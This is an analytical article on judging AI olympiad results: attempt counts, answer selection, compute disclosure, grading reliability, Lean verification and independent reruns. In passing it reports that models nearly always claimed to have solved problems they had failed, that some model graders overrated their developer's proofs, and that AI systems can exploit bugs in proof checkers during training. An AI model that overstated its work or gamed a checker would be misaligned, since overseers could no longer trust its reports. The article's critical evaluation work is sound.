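| Figure | What a reader can do with it | An entry or test that gave it |
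|---|---|---|
| Time taken on each problem | Check the time limit | NVIDIA, IMO 2026 |
| Type of chip and chip-hours per problem | Compare systems and estimate the cost of repeating the run | NVIDIA, IMO 2026 |
| Tokens or model calls, with the models' names and settings | Recalculate the cost when prices change | Sakana AI, AtCoder 2025 |
| Spending on failed and unfinished runs | Find the full cost of a solution | *Eureka* |
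| Computing used for any training during the test | Count work that would otherwise pass as preparation | AlphaProof, in later benchmark figures |
| The released version's score on the same paper | See what users will get | Google DeepMind, Deep Think 2025 |

A company that considers the exact numbers a trade secret could publish a range, such as 1,000 to 10,000 GPU-hours. That would reveal fairly little to a competitor, but in the example of costs falling tenfold a year, it would cut the forecaster's uncertainty from three years to one.

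## Count the attempts and see how answers were chosen

The systems in these entries use much of their computing to try the same problem hundreds or thousands of times, and the judge or graders see only a few of the results. Someone who knows only the final score can't tell whether the system usually solves problems of that kind or solved this one once in a thousand tries.

### What repetition does to a success rate

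Let *p* be the chance that one attempt solves a problem, and suppose the system makes *k* attempts that succeed or fail independently. All of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

If each independent attempt has a 10% chance of success, the chance that 50 attempts all fail is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so the chance of at least one success is 99.5%. If each attempt has a 1% chance, the chance of at least one success is 39% in 50 attempts and 99% in 500. Papers often call the one-attempt figure "pass@1" and the figures for 50 and 500 attempts "pass@50" and "pass@500". If a headline omits the label, readers can't tell which figure it gives.

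The formula needs a value of *p* for each problem, and using an average over many problems can mislead. A system that solves 10% of problems on one attempt might have a 10% chance on every problem, so 50 attempts would solve nearly all of them. Or it might always solve the same 10% and never solve the rest, so 50 attempts would still solve 10%.

Moshkov and colleagues found a result between these extremes when they tested NVIDIA's IMO system on 30 practice problems. Models from three other companies marked the top-ranked proof of each problem, for a maximum of 210 points. With 128 attempts per problem from one version of NVIDIA's model, the proofs earned 135 points. Doubling the attempts raised the total only to 139. Using the same number of tokens for 64 attempts from a differently trained version instead raised it to 159. More attempts by the same model mostly repeated its failures, while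 the second version could solve some problems the first couldn't.

### Something has to recognise the right answer

The 99.5% is the chance that at least one of the 50 attempts is correct. The entry earns the points only if something picks out a correct attempt.

In a programming contest, the judge can identify a correct answer among a system's attempts, up to a limit. At the IOI, a system that makes 50 attempts can submit them all. At the ICPC, rejected programs count against an entry only in a tie-break, so OpenAI's system could make nine submissions on one problem at the 2025 finals with little penalty. Selection is even easier for a system that writes formal proofs, because Lean can check every attempt before the system submits anything.

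When the answer is a single number, as in the AIME, the system can submit the most common answer among its attempts. This works if the correct number turns up more often than any particular wrong one. Written proofs can't be tallied this way, so at the IMO the system has to rely on a model's evaluation of them.

Suppose one attempt in ten is correct, and a checking model accepts 90% of correct proofs and 10% of wrong ones. From 50 attempts, the checking model will accept, on average, 4.5 of the 5 correct proofs and 4.5 of the 45 wrong ones. If the system submits one of the accepted proofs at random, it will be right only half the time. Making 5,000 attempts doesn't help, because the number of accepted wrong proofs grows at the same rate as the number of accepted correct ones.

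More generally, if the checker accepts a share *a* of correct proofs and a share *b* of wrong ones, the chance that an accepted proof is correct is

*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

For a formal checker, *b* is zero, so every accepted proof is correct. With the imperfect checker, an accepted proof is much less likely to be correct on harder problems. If only one attempt in a hundred is correct, the same 90% and 10% rates give an 8% chance that an accepted proof is correct. A checker that seems good enough on ordinary problems may therefore be of little use on a hard problem that decides the medal.

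### Three scores from the same attempts

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) gives an unusually clear measurement of how much selection matters. It describes the company's entry for the 2024 IOI, o1-ioi, a version of its o1 model with extra training on programming. For each problem, the system wrote 10,000 candidate programs and chose up to 50 to submit.

The scaffold chose which programs to submit mainly by comparing their outputs. The model wrote random test inputs, and the scaffold ran every candidate on them and grouped the programs that gave identical outputs. It ranked the groups using a trained scoring model and penalties for failed tests. Then it submitted programs from the top-ranked groups, starting with the hardest subtask. When a program solved a subtask, the scaffold used that program's outputs to rule out candidates for harder versions of the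 same task.

OpenAI also worked out what the same system would have scored if it had chosen answers at random, or if it had had no practical limit on submissions. OpenAI later tested a newer model, o3, on the same six problems.

| System | Submissions per problem | How the scaffold chose them | Score out of 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi | 50 | At random | 156 on average |
| o1-ioi, in the contest | 50 | By grouping and ranking | 213 |
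| o1-ioi | 10,000 | No selection needed | 362.14 |
| o3, tested later | 50 | The attempts that used the most computing | 395.64 |

The gold threshold was about 360, so the o1-ioi system had written programs good enough for gold. It finished just short of bronze because its selection method failed to identify them. Careful selection gained 57 points over random choice, compared with the 206 that unlimited submissions would have gained.

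No contestant may submit 10,000 programs and leave the judge to find the good ones, so the 362 points are not a contest result. They show that the submission limit was a serious obstacle for the system. The score would also be useful to a programmer who already had a complete set of tests for a task, but few do.

Even an account this open leaves the number of attempts uncertain. OpenAI's description of the contest gives 10,000 candidates for each problem, but its description of the method gives 10,000 for each subtask. If the second is right, a problem with six subtasks had 60,000 attempts.

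The o3 model made only 1,024 attempts per problem and used a far simpler selection rule, yet it passed the gold threshold within the normal limit. OpenAI ran this test after the contest. It said that the model's training data ended before the 2024 IOI and that a search had found none of the problems in it. o3 probably scored higher because more of its attempts were good, so its score depended less on selection. OpenAI did not report what o3 would have scored with 50 randomly chosen attempts, so we can't tell from its figures how much the selection rule contributed.

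NVIDIA tested a similar rule on another model, with poor results. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which anyone can download, to write 5,000 programs for each subtask of the 2025 IOI. They compared ways of choosing 50 submissions per problem from these programs. Random choice scored 300 points, and taking the programs with the longest reasoning scored 277. Their own method scored 446.75, just above that year's gold threshold of 438.3.

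That method also grouped programs by their outputs, but ranked the groups with a tournament. The model compared two programs from different groups and picked the better one, and each group went through ten such comparisons. With only 50 candidates per subtask, the method scored 332. The score kept rising with more candidates, but it fell further behind what the same candidates would have scored with unlimited submissions, because the number of good programs grew faster than the tournament could find them.

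The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad* (2025) reports that OpenAI's 2025 IOI entry used several general models, and that another model and a basic heuristic chose among their answers. Without scores for other selection methods, outsiders can't tell how much of the sixth-place result came from the models and how much from the selection, though they can for the 2024 entry.

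### NVIDIA's rounds of feedback

A year later NVIDIA published results from a scaffold that uses the judge's scores to write better programs, as well as to find the good ones. Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, call it GenCorrect. It works on each IOI problem like this:

1. The model writes up to 200 programs, and the scaffold discards those that don't compile.
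2. The scaffold sorts the rest into ten groups by the similarity of their code and picks one program from each.
3. It submits these ten programs, and the judge returns a score for every subtask.
4. The scaffold records the best score so far on each subtask. It gives the model those scores and a few of the earlier programs, and tells it to work on a subtask that still has points to win.
5. The model writes a new batch, and the cycle repeats until it has used five rounds and 50 submissions.

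NVIDIA tried this on the 2025 IOI with a small model called Nemotron-3-Nano-CC. The original model averaged 130 points with one program per problem. Further training, mostly on worked solutions written by a larger model, raised the average to 291. The trained model averaged 468 with GenCorrect, well above the gold threshold.

The score rose from 291 to 468 when the model went from one attempt and one submission to as many as 1,000 attempts and 50 submissions. The average was already 361 after the first round, with ten submissions. So about 70 points of the 177-point gain came from making more attempts and submitting ten of them, and the other 107 came during the four rounds that used the judge's feedback. Human contestants get the same feedback and can use it the same way. But a programmer who asks the small model for one program, without a judge's feedback, should expect results closer to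 the 291-point score.

The type of feedback seems to matter too. On the 12 problems of the 2025 ICPC finals, where the judge only accepts or rejects a solution, the same model solved 8.6 problems after one round and 9.4 after five. NVIDIA suggested that a simple rejection gives the model less information than the IOI's subtask scores do.

These were tests on old problems. NVIDIA removed the 2025 contest problems from the extra training data, but they could still have been in the earlier training data of the original model or of the larger model that wrote the worked solutions.

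For the 2026 IOI, NVIDIA prepared a much larger model and ran it during the contest, before the problems were public. It scored 535.4 out of 600, while the best human scored 498.27 and the gold threshold was 361.12. The first four rounds worked as before. In the fifth, the model wrote 1,000 programs for each problem, and the scaffold ran them on 100 invented test inputs to choose the last ten submissions. In total, the model made up to 1,800 attempts per problem to produce 50 submissions.

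NVIDIA accepted a weaker model in exchange for more attempts. It stored the model's numbers less precisely, which lowered its one-attempt score on the 2025 problems from 59.4% to 52.8% but let it produce text 3.7 times as fast. This trade can raise the chance of solving a hard problem. Suppose the original model has a 2% chance per attempt and the company has time for 50 attempts. By the formula, the chance of at least one success is 64%. If the faster model has a 1.8% chance per attempt but makes 185 attempts, the chance rises to 97%. The extra attempts only help if a judge or a good selector can find the successes.

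The 2026 result came from a self-run entry. Ficek and colleagues state that the system was not an official contestant and that the IOI did not supervise the run. They say it used the contestants' submission platform, had the same limits on time and submissions, and had no internet access. The platform's records could presumably confirm the score and submission times, but not that the system had no internet access or human help.

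After the contest, NVIDIA ran its standard five-round scaffold on the 2026 problems five more times. The scores ranged from 495.0 to 545.8, with an average of about 522. The live score falls inside this range, which makes it more credible but also means that the special changes for the contest may have added little. At least one of the five runs would have finished behind the best human. NVIDIA used up to 760 processors in the live run and does not present the result as a contest with equal resources.

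### Proofs that the model has to judge for itself

When the answers are written proofs, the checker is again imperfect. In July 2025, Huang and Yang reported in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Capable of Winning Gold at IMO 2025* that a publicly available Google model had solved five of the six IMO problems inside a scaffold they had built, which repeatedly checked and revised its proofs. The same model had done far worse in MathArena's test, which did not use this cycle.

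Gemini could use at most 32,768 reasoning tokens per answer and almost always ran out during its first draft, so the scaffold prompted it to review and improve the draft with another 32,768. Next, the scaffold gave the same model a grader's instructions, and the model listed the proof's faults, separating critical errors from steps that needed more justification. It then revised the proof, and the cycle repeated. The scaffold accepted a proof only if it passed five checks.

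Huang and Yang observed that the checker seldom missed a critical error and that a few more checks would very likely catch any it did miss. They had used it for some time but gave no measurements.

NVIDIA's IMO team did measure how well this kind of checking works. Its 2026 scaffold started with 384 attempts at each problem and accepted a proof only if all 16 judgements, from two versions of the model, found it complete and correct. Moshkov and colleagues tested the rule on 300 practice proofs, chosen to include many difficult and high-scoring ones. It accepted 25, of which 23 received full marks from the three outside models. It also rejected about 100 proofs that the outside models judged correct.

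Such a strict rule makes sense when attempts are plentiful. A rejected proof stays in the pool, and the system can revise it or submit it later, but accepting a wrong one ends the search on that problem. Requiring only 14 favourable judgements out of 16 would have let in roughly one extra wrong proof for every extra correct one.

One of the two failures shows the limits of repeated checking. A counterexample refuted the proof's answer, yet three versions of NVIDIA's model had given the proof full marks in all 24 of their judgements. If each judgement had an independent 50% chance of missing the error, all 24 would miss it about once in 17 million cases. The judgements were evidently prone to the same mistake, so a company's statement that its system checked a proof dozens of times is weaker evidence than the number of checks suggests.

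### The hints in Huang and Yang's test

The first two versions of Huang and Yang's paper gave only hint-assisted solutions to Problems 1 and 2. The prompts suggested induction for Problem 1 and analytic geometry, which uses coordinates, for Problem 2. Jun Wu, quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), objected that the researchers had added many steps and had published only the concepts behind them. The commentary itself says it is unclear how much one had to "cheat" to get the solutions.

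Huang and Yang replied that the hints were general and only narrowed the search, since a larger system would try standard methods such as induction anyway. They then removed the hints, changed nothing else in the code, and got solutions to both problems, though this took more computing. They also released the code. In a later version of the paper, the scaffold solved the same five problems without hints when they ran it with xAI's Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5.

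The new solutions show that the system could solve those problems without hints, but they don't show how much the hints had helped. Suppose a run has a 2% chance of success without a hint and a 20% chance with one. Reaching a 90% chance of at least one success would take 114 runs without the hint and 11 with it. The system can solve the problem either way, but without the hint it needs about ten times as many runs and may not finish before the exam ends.

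Huang and Yang say they ran the procedure "some number of times" but don't give the number. The page for their code, Yang and Huang's *IMO 2025 Problem Solver* (2025), gives a default of 10 parallel runs and recommends 10 to 20 for harder problems. The published logs are examples of successful runs, so they are good evidence that the scaffold can produce these proofs but almost no evidence of how often it does.

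A fair way to use strategic advice is to give every problem the same suggestions and count all the attempts. NVIDIA's IMO system did this with eight prompts, including one with advice to look for counterexamples and another with advice to break the proof into smaller results. Nobody had to know in advance which suggestion suited which problem.

### What to ask the developer

It helps to ask first for the number of complete attempts at each problem and the average score from a single attempt. "One submission per problem" doesn't give the number of attempts. NVIDIA, for example, submitted one proof per problem at the IMO after generating hundreds. For a programming contest, the score from random submissions and the score with no submission limit are also useful. OpenAI's figures for 2024 show how much the selection method and the submission limit can affect the result.

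How the developer decided when to stop also matters. If it chose the number of attempts beforehand, the success rate has its usual meaning. If it kept trying until an attempt succeeded, a success was to be expected eventually, and the informative figure is the number of attempts. One success on the 40th attempt suggests a chance of about 1 in 40 per attempt.

Complete runs need a separate count, because a developer might run its whole scaffold several times, perhaps with different settings, and report only the best result. The best of NVIDIA's five extra runs on the 2026 IOI problems scored 24 points above the average, which gives an idea of the effect. The developer should list every run on the contest's problems, including those it abandoned, and explain why it discarded any of them. Reporting only the best run is the same problem as companies not disclosing failed entries, but it can happen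 within a single publicly known entry.

The most important facts about selection are whether a person, a model, a formal checker or the contest's judge picked the answers, and what information the selector had. It also matters which problems the developer used to tune the selection rules, because a score on those problems is weaker evidence than a score on new ones. OpenAI tuned its 2024 rules on earlier IOI problems, and NVIDIA used the 2025 contest to prepare for 2026. Both approaches are sensible.

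Finally, the developer should say what the system did with the problems it couldn't solve. The mathematician Daniel Litt asked whether the 2025 gold-medal systems had submitted wrong answers to Problem 6, because this affects how useful such models would be to mathematicians. OpenAI's Alexander Wei replied that its model "knew" it had no correct solution, and the company submitted none. The IMO gives no credit for withholding a false proof, but a mathematician might value that more than another seven points, because it could save a day of looking for the error.

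## Check who graded the answers and by what standard

Two careful graders can give the same written proof different marks. This mattered a great deal at the 2025 IMO, where OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported exactly the 35 points needed for gold, so losing a single point would have put either one below the cutoff.

Students faced the same risk. Evan Chen, the US coach who rates problem difficulty, was a coordinator that year. He noted in *IMO 2024 and 2025*, written as vEnhance (2025), that the students ranked 9th to 90th had all essentially solved five problems. Only about 70 contestants won gold, so some 20 students did roughly what the two AI systems did but got silver, presumably because the coordinators deducted a point for some flaw.

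### How coordinators arrive at a mark

Coordinators begin by trying the problem themselves. In 2024, Chen's problem was about a snail that has to cross a grid from the top row to the bottom. Every row in between hides one monster, and no column has more than one. When the snail meets a monster, it goes back to the top but remembers where the monster was. Students had to find the smallest number of attempts that guarantees a crossing.

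The coordinators then spent most of a day drafting the marking scheme. They don't see any scripts beforehand, so they have to predict what students will write. This time they could prove that every optimal strategy followed much the same pattern, which made the job easier. Their scheme listed eleven items, but only two mattered for almost all scripts.

One of those two items covered the easier half of the solution, in which the first monster the snail finds has a free cell on each side. The next row has only one monster, so it can block at most one of the two ways around. The column below the first monster is then clear all the way down. In the harder half, the first monster is at the edge of the grid. An outsider might well give three points to a script that worked out one of the two cases. Under the official scheme, the idea behind the easier case earned one point, and vEnhance reports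 that most scripts scored 0, 1 or 7.

The scripts arrived in the afternoon, and one coordinator read them from about three o'clock until one in the morning. Meetings with the team leaders started the next day. In these meetings, a leader makes the best honest case for the student, and the coordinators try to treat every country alike. He spent much of several meetings explaining how the marking scheme defined two of its items.

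In 2025 he marked Problem 3, which asks for the smallest constant *c* that limits how fast a certain kind of function can grow. The marking scheme was harsh, and several times he had to call over the problem's captain to assure a leader that it really was that strict. The scheme still did not cover some of the mistakes students made. Some students gave a value of *c* that was too low because of a small, fixable slip, and others gave an example function that worked except at a single value. The coordinators had instead argued at length about a deduction that he thinks no student ever used.

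An outside grader is most likely to go wrong in cases like these. One grader may see a nearly complete proof with an arithmetic slip and give it 6, while another may see a wrong answer to a question that asked for a number and give it much less. Coordinators settle the matter once and apply the decision to every script. An outsider without the marking scheme has to decide alone. A developer marking its own system's work also has a team leader's motive to want a high score, with no coordinator to challenge its marks.

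The marking scheme matters much less for a complete proof, which earns seven points under any sensible standard. Readers judging either company's entry therefore mainly need to know whether its five proofs were complete.

### The two scores of 35

OpenAI's Alexander Wei said that three former IMO medallists independently graded each proof, and that the company finalised the scores only after all three agreed. That is stricter than taking an average or a majority. But he did not give the graders' first marks, so readers can't tell whether all three gave full marks from the start or one of them had doubts and later changed their mind. He also did not say whether the graders knew whose proofs they were reading.

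Jackson (2025), in *OpenAI Model Wins Gold at International Mathematical Olympiad*, reported the objection that OpenAI had not followed the IMO's official guidelines, so nobody could verify its claim to a gold medal. Thang Luong, who led Google DeepMind's rival entry, was one of those who raised it. Joseph Myers, a coordinator, had made much the same point before the exam, when there was no result to criticise. In the discussion that Jiang opened, he wrote that the official marking schemes are not public, so a developer that wanted a proper independent assessment should have asked the organisers to let coordinators mark its proofs after the students'. After OpenAI announced its result, Myers said he didn't think any of the 91 coordinators in Australia had assessed its scripts.

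OpenAI's best answer to this objection is that it published the proofs. It claimed only full marks and zeros, and any competent reader can check a supposedly complete proof for gaps. The lack of an official marking scheme would be a serious problem if OpenAI had claimed four points for a partial solution, because outsiders could not have checked that score.

Luong and Lockhart wrote that Google DeepMind's results were "officially graded and certified by IMO coordinators", who used the same criteria as for students. sragavan99 objected to this sort of language, and described how employees of an AI company took laptops to graders at a dinner just after the closing ceremony and asked them to mark solutions on the spot. The coordinator quoted in *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* told a similar story. That coordinator explained that real coordination uses the confidential scheme, the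 leaders' arguments, and discussion with other coordinators and the problem captains to keep the marks consistent, none of which is part of a quick look at a laptop during a party.

Neither grader named the company with the laptops, so it would be unfair to assume that Google got its marks this way. Dolinar, the IMO's president, publicly confirmed Google's 35 points and said that graders had found the solutions "clear, precise and most of them easy to follow". His confirmation carries far more weight than a favour from a tired coordinator, but it leaves unclear how many people read each proof and whether they consulted the problem captains. The safest reading is that the IMO stands behind Google's score, although the scripts may not have gone through every step that a student's script does.

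Outside readers mostly agreed with both sets of marks. Davis and Marcus (2025), in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?*, judged all five answers from each company correct but thought three of OpenAI's were clearly worse than Google's. On the geometry problem, Google's system gave a classical proof of the kind the problem's authors probably had in mind, while OpenAI's turned the diagram into more than 300 lines of algebra. Davis and Marcus compared the style of OpenAI's system to that of an unpractised speaker who keeps muttering reassurances, but did not think it should lose points for this.

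A commenter on the coordinator's remarks read both companies' answers to Problems 1, 4 and 5 and expected sevens for all of them, but complained that OpenAI's proof of Problem 4 was roundabout. A participant in Jiang's discussion, however, could not understand OpenAI's proofs and worried that the score would depend on how charitable the grader was.

That worry is reasonable, because a generous grader can fill a gap without noticing it, but none of these readers identified one. The evidence is weaker for Problems 2 and 3, which the commenter had skipped.

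Small doubts about each proof can add up to a larger doubt about the medal, because losing a single point would lose the gold. Suppose there is a 5% chance, independently for each proof, that the coordinators would have taken off at least one point. The probability that all five proofs keep full marks is then 0.95⁵, or about 77%. Even at 1% per proof, there is about a 5% chance of losing the gold. These doubts barely affect the more useful claim that OpenAI's system had essentially solved five hard problems.

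### Proofs that a computer marked

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, and the US company Harmonic mostly avoided the question of whom to trust as a marker, because their 2025 systems wrote proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. *Seed-Prover* (2025) describes ByteDance's system, and *Aristotle* describes Harmonic's. Each system eventually solved the same five problems as OpenAI's and Google's systems.

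Lean checks every step of a proof, but an author can leave a placeholder for an unfinished step, so a grader also has to confirm that the final version contains none. Harmonic counted a problem as solved only if the proof had no placeholders and no unsound axioms. This kind of checking is especially useful for long proofs, and some of Seed-Prover's may exceed 1,000 lines of code.

Harmonic's work on Problem 4, which concerns an infinite sequence of positive whole numbers, shows the kind of error Lean can catch. In an informal draft, the system wrote that the sequence becomes strictly decreasing, and that this is possible only if it eventually becomes constant. A strictly decreasing sequence can never become constant; the draft had mixed up several meanings of "decreasing". A sympathetic reader might have let this pass because the main idea was sound, but the system had to fix the argument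 before it could pass Lean's check.

Formal checking has also exposed mistakes that human readers missed. *A Lean Dataset for International Math Olympiad* (2024) describes an earlier report that GPT-4 could write a correct proof of a 2022 IMO problem. When the dataset's creators wrote a formal version, they found the proof lacked a crucial step.

A person still has to check that the formal statement means the same as the problem on the exam paper. People translated the problems into formal language for both companies, and mistakes are easy to make. Problem 3 in 2025 was about functions for which *f*(*a*) always divides *b*ᵃ − *f*(*b*)^*f*(*a*). In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, and every positive number divides 0. If the translator used that kind of subtraction, the condition would hold whenever the second term was larger. Even *f*(*n*) = *n*² would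 then qualify, and the constant the problem asks for would not exist.

The translator would probably discover that mistake, because nobody could prove the expected answer. A mistake that makes the problem easier is more dangerous, since the system can prove the easier statement and Lean will accept the proof. *A Lean Dataset* reports that some published formal proofs had simplified the original olympiad problem, and that one version of a 2009 problem contained an error in the statement. The statement is usually short, so an outsider who trusts Lean can read those few lines and the definitions they use, and leave the proof to the computer.

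An official translation would make that check easier. Kevin Buzzard suggested one to the organisers of the 2025 IMO but got no reply. He worried that a team could privately try several translations until it found one its system could handle.

In 2025, both companies solved the geometry problem with separate software outside Lean, so confidence in that answer depends partly on that software. Myers also warned that confirming that a Lean file really proves what it appears to is harder than people might hope, and that AI systems can discover bugs in the checking process during training. Published proofs are therefore worth rechecking with a fresh copy of Lean that the developer did not set up.

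Lean also gives no partial credit. A formal proof missing one small step scores zero, whereas a coordinator might give a similar written proof six points.

A formal proof also doesn't reliably show when it was completed, which mattered for ByteDance's score. The IMO invited the company to take part and required it to submit its proofs by 18 July, the day before the closing ceremony. Seed-Prover finished four problems by then and completed Problem 1 after the deadline. Four complete proofs are worth 28 points, seven short of gold. The results table in ByteDance's paper lists four problems out of six, with five "post-competition", but the paper's opening summary mentions only the five. *Aristotle*, Harmonic's paper, credits ByteDance with a gold-medal score, so a reader who relied on it would not learn about the late proof.

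*Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) reports that a later version of the system solved the same five problems in much less time. That was technical progress, but by December the problems had been public for months, so the later result can't change the July score.

### How lenient model graders can be

Many developers now use language models to grade proofs, because experts are slow and expensive. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave an early warning about this in *Proof or Bluff?*, which tested 11 models on the 2025 US olympiad. Their four expert graders had each been on a national IMO team or reached the final stage of selection for one, and two of them independently marked each problem. The US olympiad doesn't publish its marking schemes, so the team wrote its own and practised on three problems from the previous year. In the first batch, the experts didn't know which model had written each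 proof, but five models tested later were not fully anonymous.

The models' scores are now out of date. The best model averaged 12.6 points out of 42, and seven of the 11 averaged 2 points or fewer. Yet the models nearly always claimed to have solved the problem.

Petrov and colleagues then asked three models to mark the proofs, giving them the marking scheme, a correct solution and an example of a marked proof. OpenAI's o3-mini gave its own proofs an average of 19.5 points, while the experts had given them 0.9. A newer OpenAI model, o4-mini, was much closer to the experts overall but gave OpenAI's models 41.3% more points than the comparison with human marks justified. It gave o1-pro, another OpenAI model, 12.8 points instead of 1.2. A company that relied on either grader could have sincerely announced a score many times too high.

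Model graders improved quickly. In late 2025, *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues) described one built from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. On 30 hard olympiad-style problems, its scores for various public models had a correlation of 0.93 with experts' scores. Across 170 of Google's internal models, the correlation was 0.87.

These figures are only limited evidence that the grader marks accurately. Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, so a grader that gave every model exactly five points too many would still have a perfect correlation of 1. The comparison also uses each model's overall score, so mistakes on individual proofs can cancel out. That is fine for ranking models during development, but an olympiad entry depends on five or six individual marks. Luong and colleagues used human experts to grade all their main results on proofs.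 *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) found that blind expert marks and the automatic grader's marks were highly consistent for one full run of each of two models, but it too treats expert marking as the gold standard.

Proofs are harder to grade than short final answers. When Luong and colleagues had a model mark such answers, its marks differed from those of human graders on only 9 out of 800.

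### How often graders agree on a single proof

Experts disagree too, and more recent studies have measured how often. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in correct solutions from the 2025 US olympiad, and two experts marked the resulting 48 solutions. *IMProofBench* (2025) compared several experts' marks on proofs about research-level questions. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) compared model graders with human marks that Luong and colleagues published for 1,000 AI-written proofs. The models were given a correct solution, and a mark of 6 or 7 counted as a pass.

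| Who marked | Scale | Agreement | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two experts, olympiad solutions with planted errors | 0 to 7 | 58% gave the same mark; 85% were within one point | Ospanov and colleagues |
| Pairs of experts, research-level proofs | 0 to 3 | 56% gave the same mark; 90% were within one point | *IMProofBench* |
| Claude Opus 4.7 against experts, 200 proofs | Pass or fail | 85.5%; failing every proof would give 71.5% | Grayzel |
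| Three cheaper models that must all pass a proof, against experts, 1,000 proofs | Pass or fail | 87.9%; failing every proof would give 65.9% | Grayzel |

Two qualified people therefore give flawed proofs different marks about four times in ten. This is a reason to doubt partial credit awarded by a company's own graders. It is less of a concern for complete proofs, because the experts in *IMProofBench* largely agreed on whether a solution had succeeded, and most of their disagreements were about what had gone wrong in the failures.

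Ospanov and colleagues also tested how much a marking scheme helps models grade. They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and penalises large differences more than small ones. Agreement between the two experts was 0.76. No model reached 0.70, even with the scheme and a correct solution, and the best model without either reached 0.53. Having both raised models' scores by only about 0.06 on average, partly because some weak models did worse with them.

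This is only indirect evidence about OpenAI's graders, who were former medallists rather than language models, but it suggests that marking flawed proofs without a scheme is risky. Graders who write their own scheme may recover some of the lost accuracy. In *RefGrader* (Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues, 2025), models studied correct solutions and wrote a scheme for each problem before marking. They then agreed better with human graders and gave partial credit more consistently.

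Grayzel's results show why a high agreement rate can still leave doubt about a contest score. The strictest rule accepted a proof only if all three models passed it, but human experts had failed about one in seven of the accepted proofs. If each accepted proof had that chance of being wrong, the chance that five were all right would be only 46% (0.855⁵).

As with a system's own checker, the risk that an accepted proof is wrong depends on what share of the proofs are good. Only about a third of the proofs in Grayzel's test deserved a pass. If nine in ten had been good and the three models had made mistakes at the same rates, about 99% of the accepted proofs would have been right.

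### When a company's own grading is good enough

A company can make a believable claim about complete proofs without the IMO's help. The most important step is to publish every answer exactly as the system wrote it, including the failures, so that outsiders can correct the company's graders.

The company should also choose graders who have no stake in the result and hide from them where the proofs came from. It could do this by mixing the system's answers with students' answers and with flawed proofs from other models, all in the same format. The flawed proofs also show whether a grader is paying attention. Hiding the source would have been difficult with OpenAI's 2025 proofs, because graders would have recognized their odd style.

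*QEDBENCH* (2026) offers a good marking procedure. Two experts independently mark each proof where possible, and a third settles any disagreement. The experts must give full credit to any complete proof, even if it takes a different route from the reference solution. They also write down their reasons and note where each error occurs. A company that followed this procedure could publish the first two marks alongside the final one, so readers could see how much the experts disagreed.

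Finally, the score should be high enough to meet the threshold even after losing a few points. The two experts in the study by Ospanov and colleagues differed by an average of 0.62 points per solution. A grader who was that lenient on all six problems would overstate the total by almost four points. OpenAI had no margin above the threshold in 2025. In 2026 the threshold was 29, so a company that awarded itself 42 could be wrong by 13 points and still have reached gold level. However, a single missing step could disprove its claim to a perfect score.

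A company most needs the official graders when its result depends on partial credit. NVIDIA's 2026 entry would have missed gold without the one point it got on each of Problems 3 and 6. The IMO's own graders awarded those points, so the result is credible. If NVIDIA had chosen the graders, outsiders could have confirmed its four complete proofs but would have had no good way to decide whether the two unfinished answers deserved a point each.

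## Compare with independent reruns and later results

A *rerun* can test whether someone other than the developer can get equally good answers, which grading the original answers can't show. In a rerun, that person repeats the test on the same problems and controls the computing, the attempts and the grading.

In July 2025, outsiders could not rerun either gold-medal entry because neither system was public. Testers had to use publicly available models with their own scaffolds, on problems that had already appeared online.

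### What a rerun can and cannot test

A high score from a public model is good evidence that other people can get the result, whatever happened in the company's own run. A low score is harder to interpret, because the tester may have run the model badly.

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes several such mistakes at the testing project MathArena. MathArena first limited each model to 20 tool uses on a set of mathematical programming puzzles. Increasing the limit to 200 raised one DeepSeek model's score from 25% to 50%. A Google model did much worse when the prompt included "think step by step", which seemed to make it stop reasoning too soon. Some online services ran OpenAI's open models at medium reasoning effort regardless of the setting.

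MathArena now tries to reproduce a developer's own figures before it publishes a score, and investigates if it can't. A tester who skips this step can easily make a good model look poor.

Late testing can inflate a model's score, because the model may have learned the problems. Luong and colleagues found that xAI's Grok 4 Heavy scored 76.2% on the 2025 US olympiad, which was several months old, but 11.1% on 18 problems that IMO medallists had written for the test. The new problems may have been harder, but Google's gold-medal system fell only from 69.0% to 61.1%, so difficulty probably doesn't explain all of Grok's drop. Luong and colleagues suggested that some models had overfitted to known problems.

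### MathArena's test of public models

MathArena ran public models on the 2025 IMO problems soon after the exam. *MathArena* (2025) describes the method, which gave the models much more help than a single prompt would:

1. The model wrote 32 proofs for a problem.
2. The same model judged the proofs in a knockout tournament, comparing two at a time until one was left.
3. MathArena repeated the process four times for each problem, so each model wrote 768 proofs and submitted 24.
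4. Two human experts independently marked each submitted proof without knowing which model had written it. They used a marking scheme that the graders had drawn up themselves.

| Model | Average score out of 42 | Cost of one run through the paper |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (released after the exam) | 16.0 | $54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.3 | $108 |
| o3 | 7.0 | $56 |
| o4-mini | 6.0 | $26 |
| Grok 4 | 5.0 | $132 |
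| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 2.9 | $15 |

Bronze required 19 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest of the models available at the time of the exam, but was almost six points short of bronze. OpenAI announced its score of 35 points three days after the second paper.

The selection step seems to have mattered a great deal. One judge looked briefly at some of the proofs that the tournament had rejected, found many of them very weak, and estimated that without selection the score would probably have been below 10%, or about four points. This was an impression from a small sample, but it suggests that Gemini would have scored much less than 13 points if asked for only one proof per problem.

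### Two explanations for the gap

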